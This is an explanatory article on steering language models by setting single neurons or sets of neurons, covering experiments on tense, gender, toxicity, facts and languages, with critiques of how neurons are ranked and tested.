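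In the prediction test, length was clearly distributed across many units, yet changing a few units still affected it. In one example, the model shortened a 22-word sentence to 7 words. When the researchers multiplied the ten most length-related units by −10, the summary grew to 19 words. Multiplying them by 10 cut the summary to 6 words but also scrambled the word order ("may miss Russia against match"). Doing the same to the ten least length-related units changed nothing.

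Without further training on the task, positive scaling shortened summaries only when the prompt gave detailed length instructions. Without that training, scaling also had little useful effect in models that use grouped-query attention, a common variant in which several attention heads share some of their computation.

### Neurons that predict grammar

To see what else the encoder's neurons responded to, Bau and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each neuron's activations for each class of word, such as past and present verbs. They then assigned each word to the class most likely to have produced the neuron's activation. They scored each neuron by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only when these assignments identify most of the words in a class and wrongly include few others.

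Some properties were strongly localised in some models but not in others. In one English–Russian model, the best neuron for detecting words inside parentheses or quotation marks scored 0.81 and the next best scored 0.15. In one English–French model, the best two neurons scored 0.35 and 0.33.

A neuron in an English–Arabic model scored about 0.66 for tense. It tends to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". Its errors include a weakly positive value on "videos", presumably because the final "s" resembles that of a present-tense verb.

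Bau and colleagues then looked up the neuron's closest match in each of the other models. Counting the original neuron, they found the best tense predictor in 8 of the 15 translation models this way. The matches in the three copying models were much weaker, and they concluded that tense emerges in models that translate but not in those that only copy. That conclusion seems too strong, because the matched neuron in one of the copying models scored 0.51 and was that model's best tense predictor.

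The encoder also represents grammatical gender, which English nouns don't have. In one English–Spanish model, neuron 269 is strongly positive on "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative on "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose translations are masculine. Neuron 120 in the same model detects plural nouns with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the model's best tense neuron. F1 depends on how common each class is, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but these results don't suggest that number is less localised than tense.

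### Setting a neuron to a chosen value

The control experiments used an English–Spanish model and followed five steps:

1. Label the words in the source and reference sentences for tense, number or gender, using automatic tagging software.
2. Match each English word to its translation with an alignment program.
3. For every encoder neuron, measure how well its activation on an English word predicts the property of the matched Spanish word. A later section discusses how far such rankings can be trusted.
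4. At every word that has the starting property, overwrite the best neuron or neurons with a chosen value, and let the decoder write a new translation.
5. Label and align the new translation, and count a success if the English word now matches a Spanish word with the desired property.

The value in step 4 is

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's mean activations for the property to change from and the property to change to, and β sets the dose. With these definitions, β has to be negative. Suppose a neuron averages −0.2 on past-tense verbs and 0.4 on present-tense ones, and we want to turn past into present:

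| β | α | Where this puts the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | further into the past |
| 0 | −0.2 | at the past-tense mean |
| −1 | 0.4 | at the present-tense mean |
| −2 | 1.0 | beyond the present-tense mean |

The 2018 preprint by Bau and colleagues gives the same formula and definitions. The description most likely swaps the two means. If μ₁ were the mean for the target property, β = 0 would put the neuron at the target and positive values would overshoot it. Such a swap shouldn't affect the results, since either version can produce any value of α, but anyone who reimplements the method as printed with a positive β will push translations the wrong way.

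### Tense

Tense was the most successful case. With only the most predictive neuron changed, at the dose that worked best, the English verbs matched the following:

| Original tense | Past | Present | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 85 (7%) | 820 (67%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) | 1,225 |
| Present | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) | 3,235 |

The success rates are therefore 67% from past to present and 49% from present to past. Few verbs kept their original tense in either direction. Among verbs that ended up clearly past or present, the change worked for 91% of the past-tense verbs and 86% of the present-tense ones. Most of the gap between the two success rates comes from verbs in the "neither" column.

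Bau and colleagues call the cases in that column partial successes, because the intervention removed the original tense. This is plausible for some of them. For example, the decoder may have rephrased the sentence to avoid a tensed verb, using a Spanish infinitive or noun instead. But a verb would also be counted in this column if the decoder dropped it, produced nonsense, or wrote a good translation that the software failed to align or label. Some verbs would probably be counted there even without an intervention, since translators often turn verbs into nouns. The paper doesn't give counts for the unmodified translations, which would have separated these possibilities.

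The best tense result came with a drop of about 2 BLEU points. The reference translations keep the original tense, so even a flawless change from "apoyó" to "apoya" lowers BLEU, as the committee example showed. Some of the drop is therefore the intended effect, and we can't tell how much comes from damage to other words.

Bau and colleagues also changed the tense of the committee sentence in all five target languages. They acknowledge that they picked examples that worked. They list values of 10 for Arabic, −20 for French, −1 for Russian and −50 for Chinese. For Spanish, 0 gave the present tense and −3 gave the imperfect, another past tense. As with the sentiment unit, the sign is arbitrary.

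The sizes of the values are more surprising. An LSTM's output always lies between −1 and 1, so if these are the values the neurons were set to, several are far outside the range the decoder was trained on. As in the example with 100 neurons, a neuron that contributes only a little to tense needs an extreme value to change it. The largest value was for Chinese, and Bau and colleagues point out that Chinese verbs usually don't mark tense. The decoder instead added an expression for an action in progress, roughly "is supporting".

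### Number and gender

Changing grammatical number worked at best 37% of the time and changing gender 21%, even though these experiments modified five neurons instead of one. Modifying more neurons didn't help.

The examples for number also show how narrow the useful range can be. Bau and colleagues changed one neuron, which is negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones, while the model translated "The interested parties":

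| Value | Spanish output | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | plural |
| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | plural |
| −0.25, −0.125 or 0 | Las partes interesadas | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | singular |
| 0.5 or 1 | Gran útil | singular |

Of the nine values, only 0.125 gives a correct translation into the singular. At 0.25 "party" becomes "question", and by 0.5 the output is nonsense ("great useful"), although still singular. All of these values lie within the normal range of an LSTM's output. At 0.125 the article and adjective change along with the noun, which Bau and colleagues attribute to what the decoder has learned about Spanish.

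### Why number and gender were harder to change

Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are more distributed than tense, which would explain why changing a few neurons has limited influence on them. But if number were spread over something like fifty neurons, we would expect changing more than five to help, and it didn't. The neurons may have been ranked badly, or overwriting many at once may have destroyed too much other information. The plural-noun neuron also fits the conjecture poorly, since it predicts number very well.

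Spanish grammar offers another explanation, at least for gender. A Spanish verb can take any tense, but most nouns have a fixed gender. To make "partes" masculine, the decoder has to produce a different noun, and in the published example it produced "partidos", which usually means political parties. Where no suitable synonym exists, the intervention can't succeed without changing the meaning, no matter how localised gender is.

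The 21% is therefore also a poor guide to how well the method would work for the purpose Bau and colleagues intended, which was to correct gender bias. In 2018, for example, Google Translate turned a gender-neutral Turkish sentence into "he is a doctor" but a matching one into "she is a nurse". Both pronouns are grammatical in these sentences, so the decoder wouldn't need a synonym to change the gender.

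In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) intervened on whole directions instead of single neurons to control tense and aspect. Aspect covers differences such as "drives" and "is driving". They computed a direction for each form from labelled sentences and added it to the residual stream of two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. When the models were free to write any sentence, this produced the desired tense 94% and 96% of the time, respectively, but the desired aspect only 66% and 51% of the time. Some grammatical properties are evidently harder to change than others even when the intervention isn't limited to a few neurons, so the small amount of a property that single neurons carry isn't the only problem.

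The success rate also fell when the context conflicted with the intervention. When the prompt asked the model to repeat a sentence or convert it to another form, the best result for tense was 73% and the worst for aspect was 18%. Translation is similar, because the source sentence biases the decoder towards the original tense, number or gender. Bau and colleagues' 67% for tense looks respectable by comparison, though the models, tasks and success measures differ too much to compare the figures directly.

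Information may be spread over words as well as over neurons. Klerings and colleagues tried changing different parts of the prompt in a handful of repetition examples. To turn "It is snowing" into the past, they had to alter every token of the verb; altering only the last one had no effect. Bau and colleagues changed neurons only at the word they wanted to affect. An LSTM passes information along the sentence, so the activations at later words could still have signalled to the decoder that "parties" was plural. If so, changing more neurons at the same word wouldn't have helped much, which fits their results.

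Representations of number and gender may also overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues studied tense, number and gender in two transformers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions called features. For each grammatical value, they collected the features that most influenced its detection in several languages. On average, two values shared 13.9% of these features, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. The researchers think this is because many languages express number and gender in the same word forms, as French does with "il".

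They then repeated the basic experiment of Bau and colleagues, changing grammar during translation, but set one feature instead of one neuron. Their gender examples used pronouns, which avoids the problem of nouns with fixed gender. Setting one feature often changed the translation and rarely affected other properties, but for some concepts it often failed. They also had to tune the feature's value for each concept and language, and extreme values could make the model repeat the same token indefinitely. Using features instead of neurons therefore doesn't remove the problems Bau and colleagues had, and the low success rates for number and gender are weak evidence that these properties are distributed.

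## From one neuron to a set: topics, facts and languages in transformers

Bau and colleagues changed one neuron out of 500 to control tense and five to control grammatical number. Transformers have far more neurons to choose from. The large version of GPT-2, for example, has 184,320 in its feed-forward layers. Many attempts to control transformers have used a set of neurons, from a handful to a couple of thousand. Researchers have picked these neurons by what activates them, by what they add to the residual stream, or by how much the output changes without them.

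### What a feed-forward neuron detects and writes

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 sentence openings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the openings often shared only their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a subject, such as television programmes. A later section discusses whether neurons with several patterns mix unrelated meanings.

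Geva and colleagues interpreted a neuron's output vector by ranking every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its vector with the output vector. If a neuron detects a pattern and promotes whatever usually follows it, the top-ranked token should match the next word in the text that activates the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance.

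Single neurons rarely determined what a layer did. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most wasn't the top token of any neuron in it.

In a 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues used output vectors to choose which neurons to control. In GPT-2, they judged that about 37% of the top tokens of sampled output vectors fitted a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One neuron promoted "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". In less than five minutes, the researchers found neurons that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank". They then set ten of these to an activation of 3, a relatively high value.

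They tested this on 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit very toxic text, and used a separate classifier to judge the toxicity of the next 20 tokens. They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
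|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without intervention | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons chosen by hand, set to 3 | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons chosen with the toxicity classifier, set to 3 | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words the model links to toxic text | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| A list of banned words | 46.9% | not given |

Setting ten of about 36,000 neurons to 3 nearly halved the rate of toxic text but raised perplexity by 17%. The comparison doesn't include ten random neurons set to 3, but the neurons chosen with the classifier partly serve as a control, because setting them to the same value had much less effect. The hand-picked neurons may also have lowered toxicity by changing the subject to something polite, without making the model any better at discussing the original subject.

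### Ranking neurons as detectors

Apple researchers chose neurons by what activates them. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, represented a concept by example sentences, which lets them treat a particular meaning of a word as a concept. They had 1,641 concepts, including "lead" as a metal and "lead" as an advantage in a race. Their method has four steps:

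1. Collect 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain the concept and 100 to 1,000 that don't.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record each unit's highest activation at any position.
3. Score each unit by how well this number separates the two groups of sentences.
4. While the model generates text, overwrite the k best units with their typical value on sentences that contain the concept, whatever the input.

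The score in step 3 is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector. To compute it, we sort the sentences from highest to lowest activation. At each sentence that contains the concept, we note what share of the sentences so far contain it, and then average these shares. Suppose the order is yes, yes, no, yes, no. The shares at the three "yes" sentences are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the average precision is 0.92.

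Their "units" are the outputs of four linear maps in every block, two in the attention layer and two in the feed-forward layer, which gives 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large. In that model, the map that feeds the feed-forward neurons detected more than ten times as many concepts as either of the maps that write to the residual stream. It has only four times as many units as either of them, so its size doesn't explain the whole difference. This fits the privileged-basis argument from the first section.

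In RoBERTa-Large, a model of 355 million parameters, the median word sense had seven units that detected it with an average precision of at least 0.95.

The evidence for control in this first paper consists of examples. Suau and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue "Once upon a time" while they held more and more of the top units for "bird" at their typical values. With 40 units held, the text mentioned a horse. With 60 it mentioned house sparrows, with 80 "chicken-like air wings", and with 200 it broke down into repeating the word "bird". When they held 100 units for the metal sense of "lead", the model wrote about nickel, zinc and copper without using the word "lead".

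Control seemed to depend on good detectors. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2021), the successful examples include smoke, gold and retirement, and the best unit for each scored above 0.99. For one sense of "work", the best unit scored 0.85. Forcing 40 units gave odd text with no clear sign of the concept, and forcing 100 gave little except "WORK WORK WORK". These examples were selected, so they suggest a relationship but don't establish it. The later paper reprints the bird example but describes a different sampling rule and uses the mean rather than the median as the typical value, so it's unclear which settings produced the text.

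### How many units it takes to change a pronoun

The 2021 paper did measure one kind of control, over the gender of pronouns. Suau and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium 1,037 sentence openings about people in various occupations, such as "The nurse said that". For each opening and each value of k, they generated 100 continuations and compared how often the model wrote "she" or "her" with how often it wrote "he" or "his". They then looked for the k that made the two equally common, a condition they called parity.

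Out of 221,184 units, the median number that had to be forced to reach parity was about 15 for "woman" and about 4 for "man". Openings with a stronger initial bias needed more units, with a correlation of magnitude 0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man". Of the 16 openings that needed more than 20 "man" units, 15 were about nurses.

They compared the text at parity with the output of two other methods. FUDGE uses a second network to predict whether a desired word will appear later, and adjusts the probabilities of the next token to match. PPLM changes the model's stored activations by following the gradient that makes a list of words more likely. These are the median perplexities at parity, as measured by a separate language model:

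| Method | Towards "woman" | Towards "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Units held at typical values | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM | 288.2 | 262.5 |

The comparison favours the units, but FUDGE and PPLM had less information to work with. Suau and colleagues gave them only the single word "woman" or "man" as a target, whereas they chose the units using hundreds of example sentences. FUDGE often reached parity only when nearly every text contained the target word. A longer word list that included the pronouns might have done better. Suau and colleagues acknowledge that better lists could help, but say it isn't obvious how to choose them.

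They also ran a check that the sentiment and translation experiments lacked. For one opening about a nurse and one about a doctor, they intervened on the top 30 units, then on the next 30, and so on down the ranking, and also on ten random sets of 30. The top 30 had the largest effect. The effect generally shrank further down the ranking, but units 121 to 150 in one case and 91 to 120 in the other had a larger effect than some higher-ranked groups. Average precision is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which units affect the output.

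Setting the same units to zero didn't remove a concept. We would expect this if many other units carry the same information, as they did in the Amazon review network. So a set of units can add a topic even if the model doesn't need those units to write about it.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that the output depends on, asking whether a few feed-forward neurons express a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Their model, BERT, fills in blanks using the text on both sides rather than writing from left to right, so the experiments measure control over a single missing word, not over generated text.

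For each neuron they computed an attribution score. Let P(x) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is x, let P′ be the derivative of P, and let a be the activation the neuron normally has on this prompt. The score is

Attr = a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

This method, called integrated gradients, raises the activation from zero to its normal value and adds up how fast the probability changes along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. A gradient taken only at the normal value would measure just the effect of a tiny change, so it could miss a neuron whose effect has already levelled off.

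In this formula only one activation changes, so we can simplify it. Substituting x = αa turns the score into the integral of P′(x) from 0 to a, which is

Attr = P(a) − P(0)

A neuron's score is how much the probability of the correct answer drops when the neuron is set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.30 without the neuron, the neuron scores 0.10.

A neuron with a high score on one prompt might just respond to its wording, so Dai and colleagues used several prompts for each fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is" and rephrasings of it. On each prompt they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept only those selected on most of the prompts. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. For each relation, they adjusted the required share of prompts until the average fell between two and five, so the 4.13 figure isn't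 evidence that facts occupy about four neurons.

On average, two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

Dai and colleagues then changed the activations of the chosen neurons. For comparison, they did the same to a similar number of neurons chosen only because they were highly active.

| Intervention | Knowledge neurons | Highly active neurons |
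|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The figures are average relative changes in the probability of the correct answer, so a fall of 29% would take it from 0.40 to about 0.28. The first row partly follows from the selection method, which gives a neuron a high score because zeroing it lowers this probability. Doubling the activations is a better test because it takes them outside the range the score covers.

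To replace a fact, they edited weights instead of activations. They took each chosen neuron's output vector v and changed it to

v − t + 8t′

where t is the token vector of the old answer and t′ that of the new one. Whenever the neuron has activation a, the layer now adds an extra a · (8t′ − t) to the residual stream. The neuron thus serves as a switch for a vector that Dai and colleagues supplied. The edit changed the model's answer 48.5% of the time and produced the desired new answer 34.4% of the time. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the desired one.

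They also tried to erase whole relations by replacing the output vectors of 20 neurons with zeros, which has the same effect as holding those neurons at zero on every input. Perplexity rose by 107% on prompts about people's place of birth, but by only 1% on other relations. Citizenship was harder to erase. Its perplexity rose from 28 to 38, still far below the roughly 150 for the other relations.

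### Do these neurons store knowledge?

If the method finds where facts are stored, it shouldn't work equally well for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to the agreement between "this", "that", "these" or "those" and the noun that follows. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words and another for the plural ones. The method identified the plural neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Grammar and facts were similar by the paper's measures of localisation, and the neurons for both lay in the top layers.

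Zeroing the plural neuron made most singular words more likely and plural words less likely, including plural words that weren't part of the search, such as "both" and "several". But it also made "scattered" less likely, even though that word can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") and is just more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule.

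The changes in probability seldom affected the model's choice. BERT preferred the grammatical word in 100% of the sentences in the main test before the edit and in 94.8% afterwards. The drop was 2 to 3 percentage points in three related tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite other researchers' measurements, in which this kind of editing worked between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and data.

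Their results count against the idea that a handful of neurons stores a fact or a rule in any strong sense. They are weaker evidence against using those neurons to control the output. Setting a neuron to zero removes some support for "these" but adds little for "this", which may not be enough to change the top choice. Dai and colleagues got their 34.4% by adding a vector for the new answer. A fair test of how well the number neurons control agreement would raise the singular neuron's activation as well as lower the plural one's, and increase both changes until the model's choice switched or the sentence became incoherent.

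### Neurons for a language

A language affects nearly every word of a text, so it is hard to control with a small set of neurons, but success is easy to measure. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted the method of Suau and colleagues to six languages, with 500 texts in each. They averaged each unit's activation over all tokens instead of taking the maximum, because a language is present throughout a text. They also added the 1,000 units with the lowest average precision to the 1,000 with the highest, because a unit whose activation reliably drops on French text is as informative about French as one whose activation reliably rises.

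They then overwrote these units with their median values for the target language and let the models write 100 texts from an empty prompt. An automatic classifier identified the language. These are average success rates over the five languages other than English:

| Units overwritten | XGLM (564 million parameters) | BLOOM (1.7 billion) | Llama 2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% | 1% |
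| Top 1,000 | 84% | 50% | 2% |
| Bottom 1,000 | 31% | 58% | 7% |
| Both | 88% | 94% | 25% |

The bottom units mattered a great deal. For Chinese in BLOOM, intervening on the top 1,000 units alone gave a success rate of 1%, compared with 89% for the bottom 1,000 and 90% for both together. Selecting only positive detectors would have missed the bottom units.

The classifier checks only the language, not whether the text makes sense. One of the Spanish examples only lists South American countries, some of them several times. Kojima and colleagues also varied k, the number of units. Success generally rose until k reached somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000, and beyond that the text became incoherent.

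Two thousand units make up 0.9% of XGLM's total but only 0.15% of Llama 2's, which may be one reason for Llama 2's weaker result. Each of these languages also made up only 0.1% or 0.2% of Llama 2's training data. Yet Llama 2 did best when Kojima and colleagues asked for a translation "into a target language" without naming one. In one set of 100 sentences, overwriting the German units raised the share of German outputs from 0 to 66%, and the BLEU score from 2.6 to 17.7. The smaller models often produced words in the right language that didn't translate the sentence, such as "Deutsch", which XGLM tended to write.

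When the prompt conflicted with the intervention, the output usually followed the prompt. When Llama 2 was asked for German, overwriting the units for another language produced that other language at most 3% of the time. The only exception among the combinations tested was when Llama 2 was asked for Japanese and the Chinese units were overwritten, which produced Chinese 96% of the time. Kojima and colleagues suggest that this is because the two languages share many characters and, in this model, many units.

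When the prompt already asked for German, overwriting the German units lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4 and raised the share of German outputs only from 96% to 99%. The reference translations were also in German, so unlike the drop in the tense experiment, none of this loss was intended.

### Choosing language neurons by entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used a different measure, which needs no ranking of texts. For each feed-forward neuron, they computed the share pₖ of tokens in language k on which its activation is positive. They divided these shares by their sum to get proportions qₖ, and calculated the entropy

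H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 20% of Spanish tokens and no tokens in the other five languages. The proportions are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. A neuron equally active in all seven languages has an entropy of ln 7, or 1.95. Tang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that were rarely active in any language. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this gave about 23,000 neurons. Most were in the lowest and highest layers, as in the models that Kojima and colleagues studied.

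They set the neurons for one language at a time to zero and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Zeroing neurons therefore impaired a language, although it hadn't removed a topic in Suau and colleagues' experiments. The size of the sets may explain the difference. Tang and colleagues zeroed roughly 5,000 to 6,000 neurons for each of these languages, whereas the topic sets usually had fewer than a hundred, so more neurons remained to carry the same information.

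The table also shows that "language-specific" is a loose description. Losing the Spanish neurons harmed French answers almost as much as losing the French ones did. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method allows this, because a neuron shared by two or three languages can still have low entropy. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons.

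Some of the neurons may respond to a writing system instead of a language. Without the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese, the same language written in different characters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy measure, makes the general claim in its title.

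English had only 836 neurons, fewer than a fifth as many as any other language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest for English across several models, and suggests the features for English are more widely distributed because it dominates the training text. The measure could also produce this pattern. Tang and colleagues think the lower layers convert other languages into representations close to English. If so, neurons that serve English would be active on text in every language, and their entropy would be high. The small count therefore doesn't show that zeroing those 836 neurons would be enough to remove English.

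### A set of neurons adds one vector

As the first section showed, adding a dose d to one feed-forward neuron adds d · v to the residual stream, where v is the neuron's output vector. A layer sums the contributions of its neurons, so if we add doses d₁ to dₖ to k of them, the total change is

s = d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + dₖvₖ

If the doses are fixed, s is the same vector on every input, so adding doses to any number k of neurons in a layer is equivalent to adding one steering vector to the residual stream after that layer.

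In the toy example, the three output vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Adding 2 to neuron 1 and 1 to neuron 3 gives

2 · (1, 0) + 1 · (−1, 1) = (1, 1)

No single neuron in the layer has an output vector that points in this direction, so a set of neurons can produce directions that none of its members can produce alone.

Most of the experiments overwrote activations instead of adding to them. If c is the chosen value for a neuron, its dose is c − a, and the total change is

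(c₁v₁ + … + cₖvₖ) − (a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ)

The first bracket is a fixed steering vector. In the toxicity experiment, the vector for each layer is 3 times the sum of the chosen output vectors in that layer. The second bracket is what the chosen neurons would have added without the intervention, which removes it. If these neurons are usually close to zero on the text, the second bracket is small, and overwriting them is almost the same as adding the steering vector.

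Scaling has no such fixed part. Doubling the activations of a set of knowledge neurons adds a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ, so the change depends on how active the neurons already are. This can be an advantage, because the intervention affects only text that already activates them.

When the set spans several layers, there is one such vector for each layer, and changes in earlier layers alter the activations of later neurons that aren't held fixed. The formula also doesn't cover all the units that Suau and colleagues used, since some help determine which tokens the attention layers attend to.

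The sum also suggests why changing a set of neurons can work when changing any one of them doesn't. Suppose some direction in the residual stream makes text more French, and 100 neurons have output vectors of length 1 that each point only slightly that way, with a cosine of 0.1. If we add 1 to every neuron's activation, the parts along the French direction add up to 10. The remaining parts, if they are unrelated to one another, mostly cancel, leaving a combined length of about √99, or 9.95. The cosine of the total with the French direction is then 10/√(10² + 9.95²), or about 0.71, compared with 0.1 for any one neuron. If the remaining parts share a direction, they add up too, and the change also has an unwanted effect.

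If the doses can be chosen freely, a large enough set of neurons can steer in any direction. In the smallest GPT-2, for example, any 768 neurons in one layer whose output vectors are linearly independent can produce every possible steering vector in the 768-dimensional residual stream. The methods in this section are much more restricted, because they choose each neuron separately and take its value from example texts or from a rule such as "set it to 3". Methods that fit the doses of a few neurons together come closer to searching for a direction, except that most of the doses must be zero.

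## What shows that a neuron controls a property

Researchers have set neurons to change the tone of reviews, the tense of verbs and the language of whole texts, and they call all of these results control. The evidence behind the word varies. Radford and colleagues found a unit that predicted sentiment and then tried setting it, while Dai and colleagues started from neurons whose removal made a fact less likely. Someone who says that a neuron controls tense could mean any of four things:

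- Prediction: the neuron's activation tells us the tense.
- Need: the model gets tense wrong without the neuron.
- Production: setting the neuron gives the tense we choose.
- Specificity: setting it changes little besides the tense.

A small example shows how prediction, need and production can come apart. Suppose a model writes positive text when a score s is above zero and negative text when it is below zero, with

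s = a₄ · (a₁ + a₂)

Neurons 1, 2 and 3 have an activation of 1 on positive text and −1 on negative text. Neuron 4 has an activation of 1 on all text.

| Neuron | Predicts the tone? | Does the model need it? | Does setting it give a chosen tone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | yes | no, because the other one keeps the sign of s | yes, 3 always gives positive text and −3 negative |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
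| 4 | no | yes, at 0 the text has no tone | no, −1 reverses whatever tone the text had |

Neuron 3 would do very well in a prediction test but would be useless for controlling tone. Neuron 4 would look essential in an ablation test, although it carries no information about tone. Specificity depends on what else a neuron affects. If neuron 1 also affected the language of the text, setting its value to 3 might make the text both positive and French.

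### Ranking neurons by how well they predict

Most searches start with prediction, because it takes only labelled text and a record of activations. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) studied neurons in LSTM translation and language models. They trained a logistic regression to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from all the activations, and ranked the neurons by the absolute values of their weights. They combined L1 and L2 penalties so that the weight could be concentrated on one neuron or spread over several.

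For the label "months of the year", only a couple of top neurons made up 25% of the total weight, compared with several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. One neuron's top ten words were the names of nine months and "presidential".

To check the ranking, they let the classifier see only some of the neurons. In one test they kept the classifier as it was, and in another they trained it again on the neurons that were left. These are its accuracies on English parts of speech in the translation model:

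| Neurons available | Same classifier | Classifier trained again |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The middle column's results were almost inevitable, because the bottom neurons are by definition those with the smallest weights and so give a classifier little to work with. The last column is more informative because it shows that even the bottom tenth of neurons holds a lot of information about parts of speech.

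A baseline that uses no neurons and gives each word its most common tag gets 91.6% of English parts of speech right, which is better than the retrained classifier did with the top 10% of neurons. In two of the twelve combinations of model, language and task, this baseline also beat the classifier that used every neuron. A classifier could therefore score well just by identifying each word from the activations.

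Researchers usually rank neurons with a classifier and then judge the ranking by how well the same classifier performs with the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, also found that this score depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the classifier, so it doesn't measure the ranking alone.

They separated the two by giving each ranking to both the linear classifier that Dalvi and colleagues used and a classifier that fits bell curves to the activations, much as Bau and colleagues did for single neurons. The "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector in multilingual BERT, so they are neurons only in the wider sense. The study covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

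In some combinations, the bell-curve classifier did better with randomly ordered neurons, or even with the worst neurons first, than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. In others, the linear classifier beat the bell-curve classifier in the same way. Only about half of the combinations followed the expected pattern, in which every good ranking beats a random one and every random one beats a reversed one.

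Part of the reason is memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and tested how well the classifiers could learn these labels. Once the classifiers used more than a certain number of neurons, the bell-curve classifier showed a smaller gap between its accuracy on real labels and on random ones. Some of its success on grammar therefore probably came from memorising each word's label.

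With the classifier held fixed, the bell-curve ranking was the best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking was the best for large ones. But the bell-curve ranking was usually the worst of the three tested for changing the model's output, even though someone looking for a single neuron to set would presumably choose it based on the classifier results.

Prediction also depends only on what activates a neuron, not on what the neuron does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream, both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John, so someone searching such descriptions for a neuron that makes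 the model write "John" could miss it.

### What the model loses without a neuron

The best-known case of a language model needing single neurons is subject-verb agreement. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues studied how a network with 1,300 units handles agreement, which is hard when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the child near the tables waits". They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how often the network still preferred the correct verb form.

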